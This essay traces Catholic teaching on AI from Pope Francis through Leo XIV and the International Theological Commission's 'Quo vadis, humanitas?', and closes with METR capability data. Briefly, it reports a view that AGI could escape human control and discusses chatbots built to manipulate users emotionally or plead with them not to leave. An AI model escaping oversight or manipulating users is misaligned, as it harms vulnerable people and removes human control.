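Francis devoted his message for the World Day of Peace on 1 January 2024 to AI, and urged nations to adopt a binding international treaty on its development and use. He wanted the treaty to encourage good practice as well as prevent harm. The main weakness of the Rome Call was that its commitments were voluntary, and companies can ignore those more easily than laws. A treaty would address this, but it would bind only the states that ratified it, and Francis left its terms and enforcement to them.

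On 14 June 2024 Francis became the first pope to address a G7 summit, at Borgo Egnazia in southern Italy. He told the leaders that the arrival of AI was a true "cognitive-industrial revolution". John Paul II had made a similar comparison in 1981, and Leo XIV would compare AI to a new industrial revolution in May 2025. The word "cognitive" distinguishes the new revolution, in which machines were taking over mental work, from the earlier one, in which engines took over physical work. Francis thought AI might open knowledge to more people and relieve them of arduous tasks, but also widen the gap between rich and poor nations and between social classes.

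He also distinguished choosing, which a machine does by applying criteria or statistics, from deciding, which a human being can do "in their hearts". His example was software that helps judges determine whether a prisoner may serve a sentence at home. It predicts the prisoner's behaviour from data about groups of people, but a person can always act in a way that the data did not suggest. This distinction led to his firmest demand. He asked governments to reconsider developing weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention, and to ban their use, because "no machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being".

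In the same year the Vatican began to regulate its own use of AI. Vatican City, the state of less than half a square kilometre that the pope rules, adopted guidelines that took effect on 1 January 2025. They ban uses of AI that discriminate against people or harm them through subliminal manipulation, and set up a five-member commission to monitor the technology and prepare further laws. Unlike the Rome Call, the guidelines have legal force, but they do not bind Catholics outside Vatican City.

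### Antiqua et nova

*Antiqua et Nova* was the Vatican's fullest statement on AI before Leo XIV's election. The doctrinal office and the Dicastery for Culture and Education issued the 117-paragraph note on 28 January 2025, the feast of Thomas Aquinas, two weeks after Francis approved it. They addressed it mainly to those who hand on the faith, including parents, teachers and clergy. The Austria-based ethicist Filipović, in an essay also titled *Antiqua et nova*, describes the note as a summary of earlier Vatican statements in a single framework. The note quotes Francis throughout.

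A writer in Commonweal, an American Catholic magazine, hears an echo of *Rerum novarum* in the title *Antiqua et nova* ("ancient and new"). The echo may be deliberate, but the two offices cite Matthew's Gospel, where a wise householder brings out of his treasure things new and old. They accept that AI is part of what Francis called an "epochal change", but the main text does not mention the industrial revolution. As late as January 2025, then, Vatican writers had the comparison available but did not organise their thinking around it.

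#### Human intelligence and machine function

The two offices first argue that "intelligence" does not mean the same thing in AI as in human beings, though people speak as if it did. In AI research, it refers to what a system can do. The offices cite the Turing test, which counts a machine as intelligent if a person cannot distinguish its behaviour from a human being's, regardless of how the machine produces its answers. In human beings, they argue, intelligence is a faculty of the whole person.

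They take their account of this faculty from Aquinas, who distinguished two ways the same mind works. *Ratio* is reasoning step by step to a conclusion. *Intellectus* is the direct grasp of a truth, on which reasoning depends. Someone following a proof line by line uses *ratio*, and she uses *intellectus* when she sees why the conclusion must be true. The offices add that the mind naturally seeks truth for its own sake and is ultimately open to God.

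The body is essential to this account. The offices hold that spirit and matter form a single nature, and reject the picture of a soul housed in a body. A child's mind therefore develops through sensation, emotion, illness and affection, not by storing information. AI learns from records of human experience without having the experience. The offices think people can gain wisdom from being ill, making peace with someone or watching a sunset, and that a device that has only data cannot match this.

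The offices also tie intelligence to relationships, because people learn with and through others. In their view, intelligence includes knowing what to say to a grieving friend as well as how to solve equations. They deny that any AI can feel empathy, because they regard emotion as a whole person's response to the world, in which the body plays a central role. They consider it wrong to pass off an AI as a person, and gravely wrong to do so for fraud. They also worry that children who grow up with chatbots may see teachers only as sources of information.

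"Antiqua et nova" concludes that AI has sophisticated abilities to perform tasks, "but not the ability to think", and that it is a product of human intelligence, not an artificial form of it. The document grants that AI's speed and skill often rival or surpass those of people. But it describes current systems as "narrow", with each designed for a limited function. That description fitted image classifiers better than the general-purpose language models already in wide use when the document was written.

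#### Work, education, health care and war

The Vatican expects AI to raise productivity, create some jobs and free people for more inventive tasks. But it also sees employers making workers keep pace with machines, monitoring them automatically and leaving them with rigid, repetitive tasks. The more serious risk is that human labour may lose its economic value, and a society devoted to efficiency may end up cutting "the cost of humanity". Leo XIII's teaching on the just wage did not address this risk. The offices reply that a person's worth does not depend on output, and that technology should not increasingly replace human work. They do not say whether this rules out replacing people in dangerous or miserable jobs, or who should support people no employer needs.

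Their judgements on education depend on the bond between teacher and pupil. AI can give a pupil immediate feedback and individual help, which is most valuable where teachers are scarce. The offices want pupils to use it within a relationship with a teacher, and think it cannot replace the teacher's physical presence. They object most to programs that give answers and write essays for pupils who should be learning to do this themselves. They also warn that AI may invent facts, and insist that anyone who uses it in education or research disclose it.

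In medicine, the offices welcome AI that helps with diagnosis and improves access to care for isolated patients. But they say that human beings must still make decisions about treatment, and that nobody should use AI to ration care mainly by cost or efficiency. They also fear "medicine for the rich", in which wealthy patients receive personalised prevention while others struggle to get basic services.

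The first limit lets a doctor rely on a program that reads scans better than she does, but she must answer for the treatment, which gives her a reason to check the program's advice. A village with no doctor is a harder case. The offices object to leaving patients to interact with a machine instead of a person, because this deepens the loneliness of illness, but they also hope that AI will reach people who now receive no care. The second consideration seems stronger for a villager who would otherwise get no treatment, though the offices do not discuss this choice.

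The offices repeat Francis's demand for a ban on the use of autonomous weapons. They argue that machines lack the human capacity for moral judgement. They also argue that when weapons make war easier to wage, they weaken the principle that war must be a last resort and encourage an arms race. A government could accept this second argument without sharing the Vatican's view of intelligence. The offices also say that the danger of AI threatening whole regions or humanity itself "demands serious attention", although they consider deliberate misuse by people the more pressing concern.

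Responsibility is a common theme in these judgements. The offices acknowledge that AI may reach results in ways nobody can reconstruct, and that human control may weaken as systems learn more independently. They therefore want an identifiable person or body to be accountable at each stage, from design to use. This is stricter than the Rome Call's statement that someone must take responsibility, but it does not settle how to divide the blame when a developer, a hospital and a doctor each make a reasonable decision and the patient is still harmed.

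#### A substitute for God

The offices' last warning is that putting a human artefact such as AI in God's place is idolatry. They think some people who have drifted away from faith are tempted to look to AI for meaning. The idols mocked in the Psalms have mouths but cannot speak, and the offices suggest that AI may be more seductive because it does speak, or at least seems to. In their view, people who treat AI as a greater being with whom to share their lives and responsibilities are worshipping humanity and becoming enslaved to their own work, since humans designed AI and produced the material it learned from.

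The charge of idolatry presupposes belief in God, but part of the argument also applies to unbelievers. Someone who defers to an AI on how to live also defers to the people who built it, chose its training material and decided how it should answer. The offices elsewhere criticise the concentration of AI in a few powerful companies, which is a reason to be cautious about treating its advice as wisdom from outside the human world.

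#### The objection to the definition

A critic could say that the Vatican has defined intelligence so that no machine could have it. A footnote supports the charge. In it, the offices write that even if a future AGI, an AI able to do the full range of human intellectual work, appeared truly intelligent, it "would still remain functional in nature". No achievement could then count against their view, which would be a decision about how to use the word "intelligence" rather than a discovery about the limits of AI.

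Other passages make their position harder to defend. The offices write that AI "cannot currently" replicate moral discernment, which suggests it might do so later. They also base their argument on AI's lack of a body, although a robot with cameras and touch sensors would partly make up for this. Another footnote describes human thought as a creative process that eludes programming, but the offices also report that AI finds solutions its programmers did not foresee.

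AI researchers also start from a definition. In 1955 the computer scientist John McCarthy and his colleagues described their aim as making a machine behave in ways people would call intelligent in a human being. Their definition of intelligence depends on behaviour, while the Vatican's depends on the nature of the person. But the fact that both sides have chosen a definition is no reason to prefer the Vatican's.

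A better defence is that the Church wants its definition to include people who cannot reason. Augustine and later theologians connected the image of God in human beings with the intellect, and the offices insist that an unborn child or an unconscious patient has the full dignity of that image. If intelligence consisted in performing intellectual tasks, a patient in a coma would have lost it, and theologians who linked her worth to her intellect would have trouble explaining why she still matters as much as her doctor. The Church therefore treats intelligence as a capacity that belongs to human nature even when a person cannot exercise it. Aquinas held a similar view seven centuries before anyone built a computer, so the charge that the Vatican devised the definition to keep machines out is unconvincing.

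This defence explains why good performance would not prove that a machine has a mind like a human being's, but it does not prove the offices' assumption that a machine could never have one. Nor is the definition a basis for predicting whether AI will outperform a radiologist or replace an accountant, because those are questions about function. The practical judgements in *Antiqua et nova* are better supported by two of its other claims, which even someone who believes that machines already think could accept: that a person must answer for a decision to treat or to kill, and that the sick and the young need human company.

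## Leo XIV's choice of name and first statements on AI, May 2025 to February 2026

Francis died in April 2025, less than three months after his offices published *Antiqua et nova*. On 8 May the cardinals elected Robert Prevost, an American who took the name Leo XIV. Over the next nine months he spoke or wrote about AI more than ten times, usually briefly. He began with the Church's teaching on labour, but his longest text of the period, from January 2026, is mainly about what people lose when software takes over their conversations, friendships and thinking.

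### The address of 10 May 2025

Two days after his election, Leo gave the cardinals a short talk, mostly about the loss of Francis, trust in God, and the path the Church had followed since the Second Vatican Council. He then explained his choice of name (*Meeting with the College of Cardinals*, 2025). He had several reasons, "but mainly" he chose it because Leo XIII had addressed the social question in *Rerum novarum* during "the first great industrial revolution". He said the Church now had the same body of teaching to offer in response to "another industrial revolution" and to advances in AI, which posed new challenges for the defence of human dignity, justice and labour.

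That was all he said about AI. He mentioned the new industrial revolution and AI together without saying that they were the same thing. The English leaves it unclear whether the challenges come from both or only from AI, but Catholic News Agency's *Pope Leo XIV shares vision for papacy in age of artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that Leo was speaking Italian, so the grammar of the translation is weak evidence of what he meant. The natural reading is that he saw AI as a prominent part of a wider upheaval.

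Two of the three things Leo XIV wanted to defend, justice and labour, had been Leo XIII's subjects. When warehouse managers use software to set exhausting quotas, they raise much the same questions about fair terms as Victorian mill owners did. The third, human dignity, is broader because AI can affect it outside work, as when a chatbot deceives a lonely teenager. Much of what Leo XIV said in the following months concerned dignity in this broader sense.

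Leo did not say whether he expected AI to destroy jobs, make them worse or only change them, or how closely the two revolutions resemble each other. He proposed no law or treaty and did not say who should act. He also did not mention that Francis had called AI a "cognitive-industrial revolution" eleven months earlier.

### How the press enlarged the sentence

Journalists soon made the claim stronger. The Associated Press, in the headline of *Pope Leo XIV lays out his vision of the papacy* (2025), published the same day, reported that he had identified AI as "a main challenge for humanity". The following May, Fortune (2026) reported that he had announced, days after his election, that he considered AI the biggest challenge facing humanity. He had said in the address that AI makes it harder to defend certain goods, but he had not ranked it against other problems such as war or hunger.

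Other writers merged the two halves of Leo's sentence. Clarke (2025), in *Pope Leo is taking a stand against the coming AI revolution*, described Social Doctrine as a "moral rampart" against the new industrial revolution, although Leo had not spoken of taking a stand against anything. A Religion News Service essay attributed Leo's choice of name to the rise of AI. A Catholic News Service report on the Diocese of Scranton's website (2025) was more careful and kept the industrial revolution and AI separate.

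Merging them is a smaller mistake than the ranking, and Leo's later statements partly excuse it. In July 2025 he told an interviewer that the danger of automation enriching only a few people was "one of the issues in the back of my mind" when he chose the name. In October, in *Address of Pope Leo XIV to Participants in the World Meeting of Popular Movements* (2025), he called *Rerum novarum* "one of the reasons" for the choice. So his main stated reason was an encyclical about workers, and AI helped to explain why that encyclical mattered again, whereas the essay reverses that order.

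### Tools, data and truth

Leo returned to AI on 12 May, when he received the journalists who had covered the conclave. His fullest early statement came on 17 June, in a message to a Rome conference on AI, ethics and corporate governance. According to a CNN report carried by KVIA, the companies represented included Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Palantir. In *Message of Pope Leo XIV to Participants in the Second Annual Conference*, Leo XIV (2025) wrote about truth, children and what is distinctive about human beings, but did not mention jobs.

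Following *Antiqua et nova*, he wrote that people should judge the benefits and risks of AI by whether it serves integral human development. He welcomed its use in medical and scientific research, but wondered how generative AI would affect people's "openness to truth and beauty" and their ability to grasp reality. He also worried about its effects on children's intellectual and neurological development. He wrote that no generation had ever had such quick access to information, but he repeated the distinction in *Antiqua et nova* between data and intelligence. He added that wisdom has more to do with recognising the meaning of life than with having data, and hoped older people would help the young acquire it, as in an apprenticeship.

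Leo also borrowed Francis's description of AI as "above all else a tool", and added that tools draw much of their ethical force from the intentions of those who use them. This is less true of a recruitment program than of a hammer, because a program trained on a company's past decisions may favor men, and a manager who uses it with the best intentions can still treat women unfairly. Francis had argued in *Laudato si'* that technological products are not neutral, and Leo later gave more weight to the choices of the people who build them.

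The message of 10 July to the AI for Good summit, a United Nations meeting in Geneva, was more political and more specific than the address to the cardinals. Cardinal Pietro Parolin, the Vatican's secretary of state, signed it on the pope's behalf, so it is better evidence of Vatican policy than of Leo's own thinking. Vatican City State's *Message from His Holiness Leo XIV to the AI for Good* (2025) described a "digital revolution driven by Artificial Intelligence" that was changing work, education, health care, government and war, and noted that about 2.6 billion people still lacked access to communication technologies. Parolin wrote that responsibility begins with those who develop, manage and oversee AI, though users share it. He asked for regulation based on more than usefulness and efficiency, and for "coordinated local and global governance".

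In *Address of His Holiness Pope Leo XIV to Catholic Digital Missionaries*, Leo XIV (2025) spoke on 29 July to Catholics who preach on social media. He expected the spread of AI to "mark a new era" in people's lives, and told his audience it was up to them to ensure that a culture formed by technology remained human. He wanted them to seek out people who were suffering instead of counting followers, since their task was to create "an encounter of hearts" and not simply to produce content. This distinction had practical importance because software could by then produce religious content in any quantity.

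### Work and the virtual pope

The next day Leo gave an interview to the journalist Elise Ann Allen for her biography of him, published in September. Catholic News Service's *Pope nixes 'virtual pope' idea, explains concerns about AI* (2025) quotes it at length. Someone had asked his permission to create an artificial pope that would give anyone a "personal audience" on a website and answer their questions. He refused because, he said, such inventions create a fake world in which people no longer know what is true. He also said that if anybody should not be represented by an avatar, "the pope is high on the list".

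Another reason to refuse, which Leo did not give, is that a program answering questions in the pope's voice would produce statements with no place in the ranking of Vatican texts, though many users would take them for his teaching. Leo also urged the priests of Rome not to have AI write their homilies. The National Catholic Reporter defends this advice by arguing that preaching is a personal act that does more than transmit information. The Vatican's media office made a similar argument in 2002 when it ruled out sacraments on the internet.

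In the same interview, Leo explained his concern about work more fully than he had to the cardinals. He said human dignity has "a very important relationship" with work, because people earn a living by using their gifts to offer something to the world. He foresaw a shortage of decent jobs, and said that if the whole world automated and only a few people had the means to live well, there would be "a huge problem coming down the line". He added that the Church was "not at all" against technological progress. Global Sisters Report's *Pope Leo's 1st formal interview* quotes another part of the interview, in which he named the widening gap between the incomes of workers and the wealthiest as a significant cause of polarisation.

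Leo seems to want everyone to have both an income and the chance to contribute through their gifts, but a society could provide one without the other. A generous state pension for everyone might solve the problem of income in an automated economy, but it would not give people that chance. Caring for a parent does, even though it is unpaid. Leo did not say which should come first if a society could no longer provide both through the same job.

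He returned to the subject on 23 October, before several hundred representatives of grassroots movements. AsiaNews' *Technology and the peripheries* (2025) reports that he credited the creativity behind AI and robotics with great progress in many areas, but said it had not reversed "the tragic exclusion of millions of people". He also regretted that weaker unions, weaker international organisations and ineffective laws had left a "void" that made people more vulnerable. His concern with exclusion was closer to that of John Paul II, who wrote in 1991 about people shut out of the modern economy, than to that of Leo XIII, who wrote mostly about people employed on bad terms. His emphasis on unions, however, comes from Leo XIII's *Rerum novarum*.

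Earlier in October, Leo had issued *Dilexi te*, an exhortation on love for the poor that Francis had begun. Georgetown University's *Resources for Pope Leo XIV's New Challenge and Moral Leadership* lists it among materials on poverty, work and AI. It is better read as evidence of Leo's concern for the excluded, which the October speech also shows, than as a statement about technology.

### Builders and children

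The Builders AI Forum brought researchers, entrepreneurs and clergy to the Gregorian University in Rome on 6 and 7 November to discuss AI products for the Church's use. In the Holy See Press Office's *Message of the Holy Father to participants in the “Builders AI Forum”* (2025), Leo told them that the important question was "who we are becoming through the technologies we build", not only what AI can do. He said that innovation can be a way of taking part in God's act of creation, since God gave people their creative capacity, and that it therefore carries moral weight, because "every design choice expresses a vision of humanity".

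This goes further than his June message, in which he stressed the intentions of users. If the designers of a companion app decide to make it plead with users who try to log off, they have already treated those users as sources of revenue, whatever the users want from the app. Leo asked builders to make moral discernment a fundamental part of their work, so that their systems would reflect justice, solidarity and reverence for life. He left them to work out what this means for each product.

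Megan Garcia, whose son killed himself after interacting with a chatbot, also spoke at the forum. Catholic News Agency's *Pope Leo XIV calls on Catholics to lead in ethical AI development* (2025) describes a researcher from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology close to tears as he retold the story.

Six days later Leo addressed a conference on the dignity of children in the age of AI. He said algorithms can influence children's decisions and preferences, and Catholic News Service quotes him calling the young "particularly vulnerable to manipulation" by them. According to *Pope calls for greater vigilance over children's access to AI* (2025), on the US bishops' conference (USCCB) website, he held governments and international organisations responsible for policies to protect minors, including updated data protection laws. But he thought monitoring would achieve little unless parents and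 teachers understood the dangers. Texas Catholic (2025) reports that he also hoped AI would be "an ally, not a threat" in children's growth. In December, according to Fortune (2026), he asked audiences to "pause and reflect" on how AI might affect children.

The idea that AI is only a tool in its user's hands is hard to apply to children. An adult can at least try to form a sensible intention before opening a chatbot, but a child is still learning to do this, and may be learning it partly from the chatbot. This is probably why Leo's most definite requests for legislation in these months concern the young.

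### Faces and voices

Leo's most developed statement of the period is his message for World Communications Day, dated 24 January 2026, whose theme he had chosen the previous September. *Preserving Human Voices and Faces* (Leo XIV, 2026) begins with two old words for a person, the Greek *prósōpon* ("face") and the Latin *persona*, which Leo connects with sound. For Leo, a face and a voice make someone present to others as a unique individual. AI can now simulate both, along with knowledge, empathy and friendship, so he concludes that the challenge is "not technological, but anthropological", meaning that it concerns what human beings are.

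Leo first warns that social media algorithms reward quick emotion over the effort to understand, and that people who treat AI as an all-knowing friend may stop making that effort. He compares this to burying one's talents, as the timid servant does in the Gospel. He also says that AI may dismantle the industries of writers, musicians and film-makers, while their masterpieces become "mere training grounds for machines". This is the only passage in which he discusses labour, and he is as concerned there about audiences becoming passive consumers as about the artists' livelihoods.

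His second worry is about relationships. Because chatbots imitate feelings, are always available and are "excessively 'affectionate'", they can become "hidden architects of our emotional states". He thinks the harm goes beyond deception, because we grow by learning to live with people who differ from us, whereas an AI that catalogues our thoughts and returns them surrounds us with mirrors. His argument is strongest against a chatbot that replaces friends a person has or could make. It is weaker for a lonely person with no prospect of friends, who might reply that a chatbot is better than no company.

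He asks for several remedies:

- Platforms should not let profit alone guide their strategies, and developers should be open about the design and moderation of their models.
- Legislators should protect people from forming emotional attachments to chatbots, and curb false or manipulative content.
- Media companies should label material that AI has generated or altered, and society should protect journalists' ownership of their work.
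- Schools at every level should teach people how AI systems work and how to check what they produce, and older adults should have the chance to learn too.

These proposals qualify his claim that the challenge is not technological. Biased data, invented facts and unlabelled images are partly technical faults, which engineers can reduce without agreeing on what a human being is. The claim is more convincing for affectionate chatbots. Better engineering would only make them more persuasive, so someone must first decide whether people should have such companions.

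Leo also made his comparison with the industrial revolution more specific than it had been in May, and based it on education rather than wages. The industrial revolution made basic literacy necessary, he wrote, and the digital revolution likewise requires people to understand algorithms, bias and the economics of AI. He also called for regulation; education alone would be a weaker response than the laws and workers' associations that Leo XIII wanted. Leo XIV warned that a handful of companies hold "oligopolistic control" of AI, which media literacy would not remove.

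### Objections from investors

The best-known early reaction came from Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm has backed OpenAI and Mistral. On 7 November 2025 Leo's account on X posted his appeal to the builders of AI. Andreessen reposted it with a picture of a magazine journalist looking sceptically at the actress Sydney Sweeney, then deleted the post after a backlash. Gizmodo's *Marc Andreessen Deletes Post Criticizing the Pope After Backlash* (2025) described the complaints against Andreessen as varied and a little confused, and said his defenders may have outnumbered his critics. The Tech Oversight Project's *Big Tech Thinks It's Bigger Than God* (2025), a campaign group's press release, accused technology executives of treating any request as "a cardinal sin". Some people close to the industry sided with the pope. *The Pope Offers Wisdom* collects praise from several people, including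 the technology commentator Liv Boeree and the musician Grimes.

Clarence-Smith's *The first American pope has emerged as one of the most lucid* quotes Andreessen's claim in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". If AI will one day cure diseases, some patients who could have been saved will die during each month of delay. Leo had not asked for a delay, though taking moral discernment seriously would sometimes cause one. A hospital that tests a diagnostic program for six months may lose patients it could have saved, but it may also protect others from a faulty program. Andreessen's claim is true of "any" deceleration only if caution never prevents more deaths than it causes, and few engineers who work on aircraft or drugs would accept that.

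Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and Palantir, has a different objection, which he did not direct at Leo's statements on AI. In four lectures in autumn 2025, he argued that the Antichrist, the biblical enemy of Christ at the end of the world, would in this century be "a Luddite who wants to stop all science" and would come to power by promising peace and safety through a world government. Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025) reports that he also worried about Vice President JD Vance being "too close to the Pope", because he fears any fusion of religious and state power. Clarence-Smith, relying on The Spectator, reports that Thiel told a Cambridge audience in January 2026 that a pope might ally himself with a "woke" American president.

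Avvenire, a newspaper owned by the Italian bishops' conference, answered Thiel in March. According to Fortune, it charged that he would replace democracy with a "superplutocracy" and that his description of the Antichrist fits anyone who places limits on progress. The second objection is a good one, because a definition that broad would include a drug regulator. But it does not answer the fear of concentrated power, which Leo shares when companies hold the power. In a July message, the Vatican had asked for both global and local governance of AI. A global body strong enough to restrain every developer would itself be hard to control. Subsidiarity gives Catholics a reason to keep as much governance as possible at the local level, but neither Leo nor Parolin explained how to divide the work between the two levels.

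### Doubts among Catholics and critics of technology

Outright Catholic objections were rare in these months. After the October speech, a blogger who reposted Esparza (2025), in *Pope Leo XIV Calls for a New 'Rerum Novarum'*, feared that a new encyclical on the subject might be "an out-and-out communist document". This is slight evidence of opposition, since it is one blogger's aside about a text that did not yet exist. In May, Catholic World Report's *Pope Leo XIV signals focus on AI* had already noted that Leo XIII rejected both socialism and unrestrained business power, and that Leo XIV seemed likely to follow the same principles. Leo XIV's praise of innovation as a share in God's creative work is also hard to reconcile with the charge of communism.

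Disconnect, a newsletter critical of the technology industry, warned soon after Leo's election that his mention of AI did not necessarily make him an ally against its spread through workplaces, since influential people were drawing attention to AI for all sorts of reasons. This was a fair reading of one sentence in one speech. By February 2026 Leo had criticised the concentration of wealth and control in the industry and regretted the weakness of unions, but he had not said when an employer may replace a worker with a machine, or what the employer would then owe that worker.

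## What the March 2026 document says about technology and AI

In November 2025 Leo XIV told the builders of AI that their designs express a view of what people are. The International Theological Commission's *Quo vadis, humanitas?* focuses more on users, devoting most of its first chapter (paragraphs 21 to 53) to how life with digital technology changes them.

The chapter opens with two temptations that can spoil development. One is to dream of an evolutionary leap in which people use science to invent themselves. The other is to trust innovation alone to improve individual lives, even though "the anonymous laws of the market and profit" often harm real people. The commission sees the wish to surpass oneself as part of human nature, but asks whether the search for a superhuman life might lead to a "subhuman" one.

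### A tool and an environment

The commission describes the relation between tool and user as circular, since each conditions the other. It agrees that inventions are a great resource when people use them well, but it does not share the common view that technology is only a tool and that separating good uses from harmful ones is therefore enough. In its example, once a country has motorways and high-speed trains, employers spread work over a wider area, people travel further to reach it, and families organise their lives differently.

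The commission thinks the effect is greater with "intellectual technologies" such as social media and AI, which influence what and how people think. People use social networks to present themselves, keep up friendships and learn what others believe. The commission therefore describes digital technology as "no longer just a tool" but "a real living environment".

A person can put a tool down, but a pupil whose class arranges everything in a group chat cannot leave the chat without losing part of her social life. Leo had called AI "above all else a tool" in June 2025, in a message the commission cites later in the chapter. Technology can be both a tool and an environment, but the two descriptions suggest different remedies. If the problem is how people use a tool, teaching them to use it well may be enough, whereas an environment may need rules that bind everyone in it. The commission does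 not go on to propose such rules.

Its account of the circle is also one-sided, because its examples show only tools changing their users. Users change digital tools too. Platforms recommend videos based on what users watch, and companies drop features that people refuse to use. Users acting together may have more influence than the chapter suggests.

### Nature, other people, oneself and God

The commission describes how technology affects four relationships in which it believes human beings express themselves. One is the relationship with nature. Artificial things now fill daily life, from genetically modified food to concrete cities, and the commission fears that people who live among them stop seeing nature as a guide to how they should act and consider only what technology makes possible. If profit is the goal, they treat nature as something to correct until it yields more. Farmers clear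 forests for intensive cultivation that eventually impoverishes the land, and mining companies pollute whole regions to supply materials for technological products. Poor regions suffer most, and the commission says that richer ones owe them an "ecological debt". It cites Kate Crawford's *Atlas of AI*, a book on the planetary costs of AI, but does not mention here the electricity and water that data centres use.

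On relationships with other people, the commission says digital media have strengthened the sense of belonging to one human family, given citizens new ways to take part in politics, and helped expose human rights abuses. But it thinks that an endless flow of information makes individuals feel like "insignificant dots", and that many online contacts never become real bonds. It also suggests why people share so much about themselves. Someone with few stable sources of identity, such as shared customs or social roles, must invent an identity, which is weak until others recognise it. She therefore competes for recognition, "even by shouting or by distorting reality". When many people do this, ordinary disagreements become conflicts over identity, and public debate splits into groups of people who "like" the same opinions. The commission believes this helps explain the crisis of Western democracies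 and leaves leaders free to make important decisions "based solely on their own will".

This account is plausible, but its steps are empirical claims that the commission supports mostly with Church documents. The commission cites no research on whether heavy social media users have weaker identities, or on whether politics became more divided in the places where people went online first.

The commission's discussion of how people understand themselves begins with knowledge. It thinks researchers are giving up theories that explain data in favour of correlations and success rates. Doctors who can predict which patients will relapse, for example, may lose interest in why they do. People who delegate calculation, reasoning and translation to AI may also become less agile and creative. But the commission says the "greatest danger" is that schools and universities will limit knowledge to what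 AI can process, and dismiss questions about ethics, meaning and God as matters of taste. In that case, it writes, "AI could effectively decide what is permissible to know".

The warning that people will stop asking questions AI cannot process applies better to programs that score and classify than to chatbots. A chatbot will discuss Aquinas or the meaning of suffering for as long as its user likes, so AI can now process such questions. The commission could reply that fluent answers discourage people from working through these questions themselves, which is a reasonable fear but a different one.

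Self-understanding also involves the body. The commission welcomes early diagnosis, better prevention and safer drugs. It objects when people treat the body as material to remodel at will, because they then feel that they "own" a body rather than that they are one. It adds that a culture can exalt an ideal body while disliking real ones, which get tired and grow old. The commission develops this point in its later criticism of human enhancement.

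The last relationship the document discusses is with God. The internet has made religious teaching much easier to find, and the commission recalls that religious communication spread widely online during the Covid-19 pandemic. It also sees a "religious market" in which people choose whatever suits their feelings, without any obligation to a community. Believers may trust search engines so completely that priests and teachers seem unnecessary. The extreme cases it lists include requests for virtual blessings and exorcisms.

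The commission writes about a "virtual God" in this context. In Genesis, God makes human beings in his own image. The commission says digital religion presents itself as able to make a God in its own image and offer this God to people who trust technology totally. In the commission's account, this virtual God, which claims to save humanity through technical performance, can then replace the "living God". Mares opened her news report with this passage and added the word "counterfeit", which makes the passage sound more central than it is. It takes up one of 164 paragraphs, and the commission does not claim that such a religion has won many followers.

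The commission moves quickly from trust in technology to worship of it. Someone who looks up a prayer on her phone is using it as a reference book, and even someone who believes whatever a chatbot tells her about scripture may only be careless. The charge of worship applies better to people who expect technology to give their lives a purpose or save them from death. The commission says such people no longer honour the Creator and have taken his place.

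### Decisions about patients, borrowers and prisoners

The chapter's most concrete worries are in paragraph 40, where the International Theological Commission expresses "serious doubts" about automated decisions in several areas:

- whether a patient receives medical care;
- whether someone gets a loan, a mortgage or insurance;
- how courts prosecute criminal cases, and whether a prisoner is likely enough to reoffend that the sentence should stand;
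- when armed forces attack and when the police intervene.

"Quo vadis, humanitas?" raises the questions of whether the data are reliable and what criteria programmers use to process them. A system can fail on either point. Suppose a bank used to charge people in one district higher interest, and more of them defaulted, partly because their loans cost more. The bank then trains a program on its past loans. The records are accurate, but if the program uses them to refuse new applicants from that district, it repeats the old unfairness.

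The commission's description of programmers choosing the criteria fits older software. In a system that learns from examples, the criteria emerge during training, and even the developers may be unable to state them. This strengthens the commission's concern, because rejected applicants cannot challenge the reason for a decision if nobody can tell them what it was.

A defender of automation would point out that judges and bank managers are also biased. The commission does not compare human errors with those of machines, so it has not shown that people decide better. Its "serious doubts" are also milder than earlier statements. It does not call for a ban, as Francis had done for autonomous weapons, or for someone to be accountable at each stage, as *Antiqua et nova* had.

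### Narrow AI and AGI

The commission distinguishes AI "in the narrow sense" from artificial general intelligence (AGI). Narrow AI quickly analyses large amounts of data and calculates probabilities. It includes systems that generate their own training data and refine their own processes, and both civilians and armed forces already use it widely. AGI is "a future, pervasive technology" that could replace all the "computational and operational aspects" of human intelligence. This wording is consistent with the view in *Antiqua et nova* that even AGI would only perform functions.

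Language models, the most familiar kind of AI, do not fit easily into either category. They can write software, translate a poem and explain a lease, so they are hardly narrow, but they cannot do everything a person can. The commission does not discuss them in this chapter, and the name ChatGPT appears only in a footnote, in the title of a study.

The commission also writes that "the development objectives are managed independently by the system". This is misleading, because companies decide what to train their models for and when to release them. The commission has better grounds for saying that companies and states cannot always control the algorithms, and for complaining that no public authority has seen how some of them work.

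According to the commission, AGI could escape human control if people knowingly let parts of their own intelligence weaken. Some people see it as destiny that humanity would then ask AI to manage the problems AI had created, and become still more dependent on it. The commission reports this view but does not endorse it. It finds a similar sense of inevitability in films and novels about machines that dominate the planet, which it treats as evidence of what people hope and fear. It concludes that the public is torn between faith that technology will correct itself and suspicion that a powerful lobby controls it.

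#### Does AGI need quantum processors?

The commission says AGI would depend on "extremely high computing speeds, made possible by the future development of quantum processors", but gives no source for this. In the preceding paragraph, it refers readers to *Antiqua et nova*, where the Vatican defined AGI by the range of tasks a single system could perform and did not mention quantum hardware.

The claim is probably wrong. The most capable AI models of 2026 run on conventional digital chips, and their abilities have broadened without quantum computers. Quantum processors may greatly speed up some calculations, such as factoring large numbers or simulating molecules, but researchers know of no way to use them to speed up every kind of computing. Speed alone also doesn't enable a machine to do more kinds of tasks. Quantum machines might one day help to train AI, but there is no good reason to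 think AGI requires them. A reader who believed the commission could wrongly conclude that slow progress in quantum computing leaves plenty of time to prepare for AGI. The rest of the chapter does not rely on the claim.

#### Is AGI "still far off"?

In paragraph 41 the commission says that the goal of AGI "is still far off", but the next sentence leaves the timing open with the words "Whether it is a distant dream or an imminent innovation". The members approved the text in 2025, and evidence from late 2026 makes "still far off" hard to defend.

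METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. A model with a ten-hour horizon succeeds at about half the tasks that would take an expert ten hours, however long the model itself needs. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's original chart showed the horizon doubling every four months. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added tasks that would take people far longer and found that some abilities were still growing exponentially.

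The gains are clearest on tasks whose answers a computer can check, and models do less well on tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America describes two tests of judgement. METR's staff found none of the new AI evaluations that models designed useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

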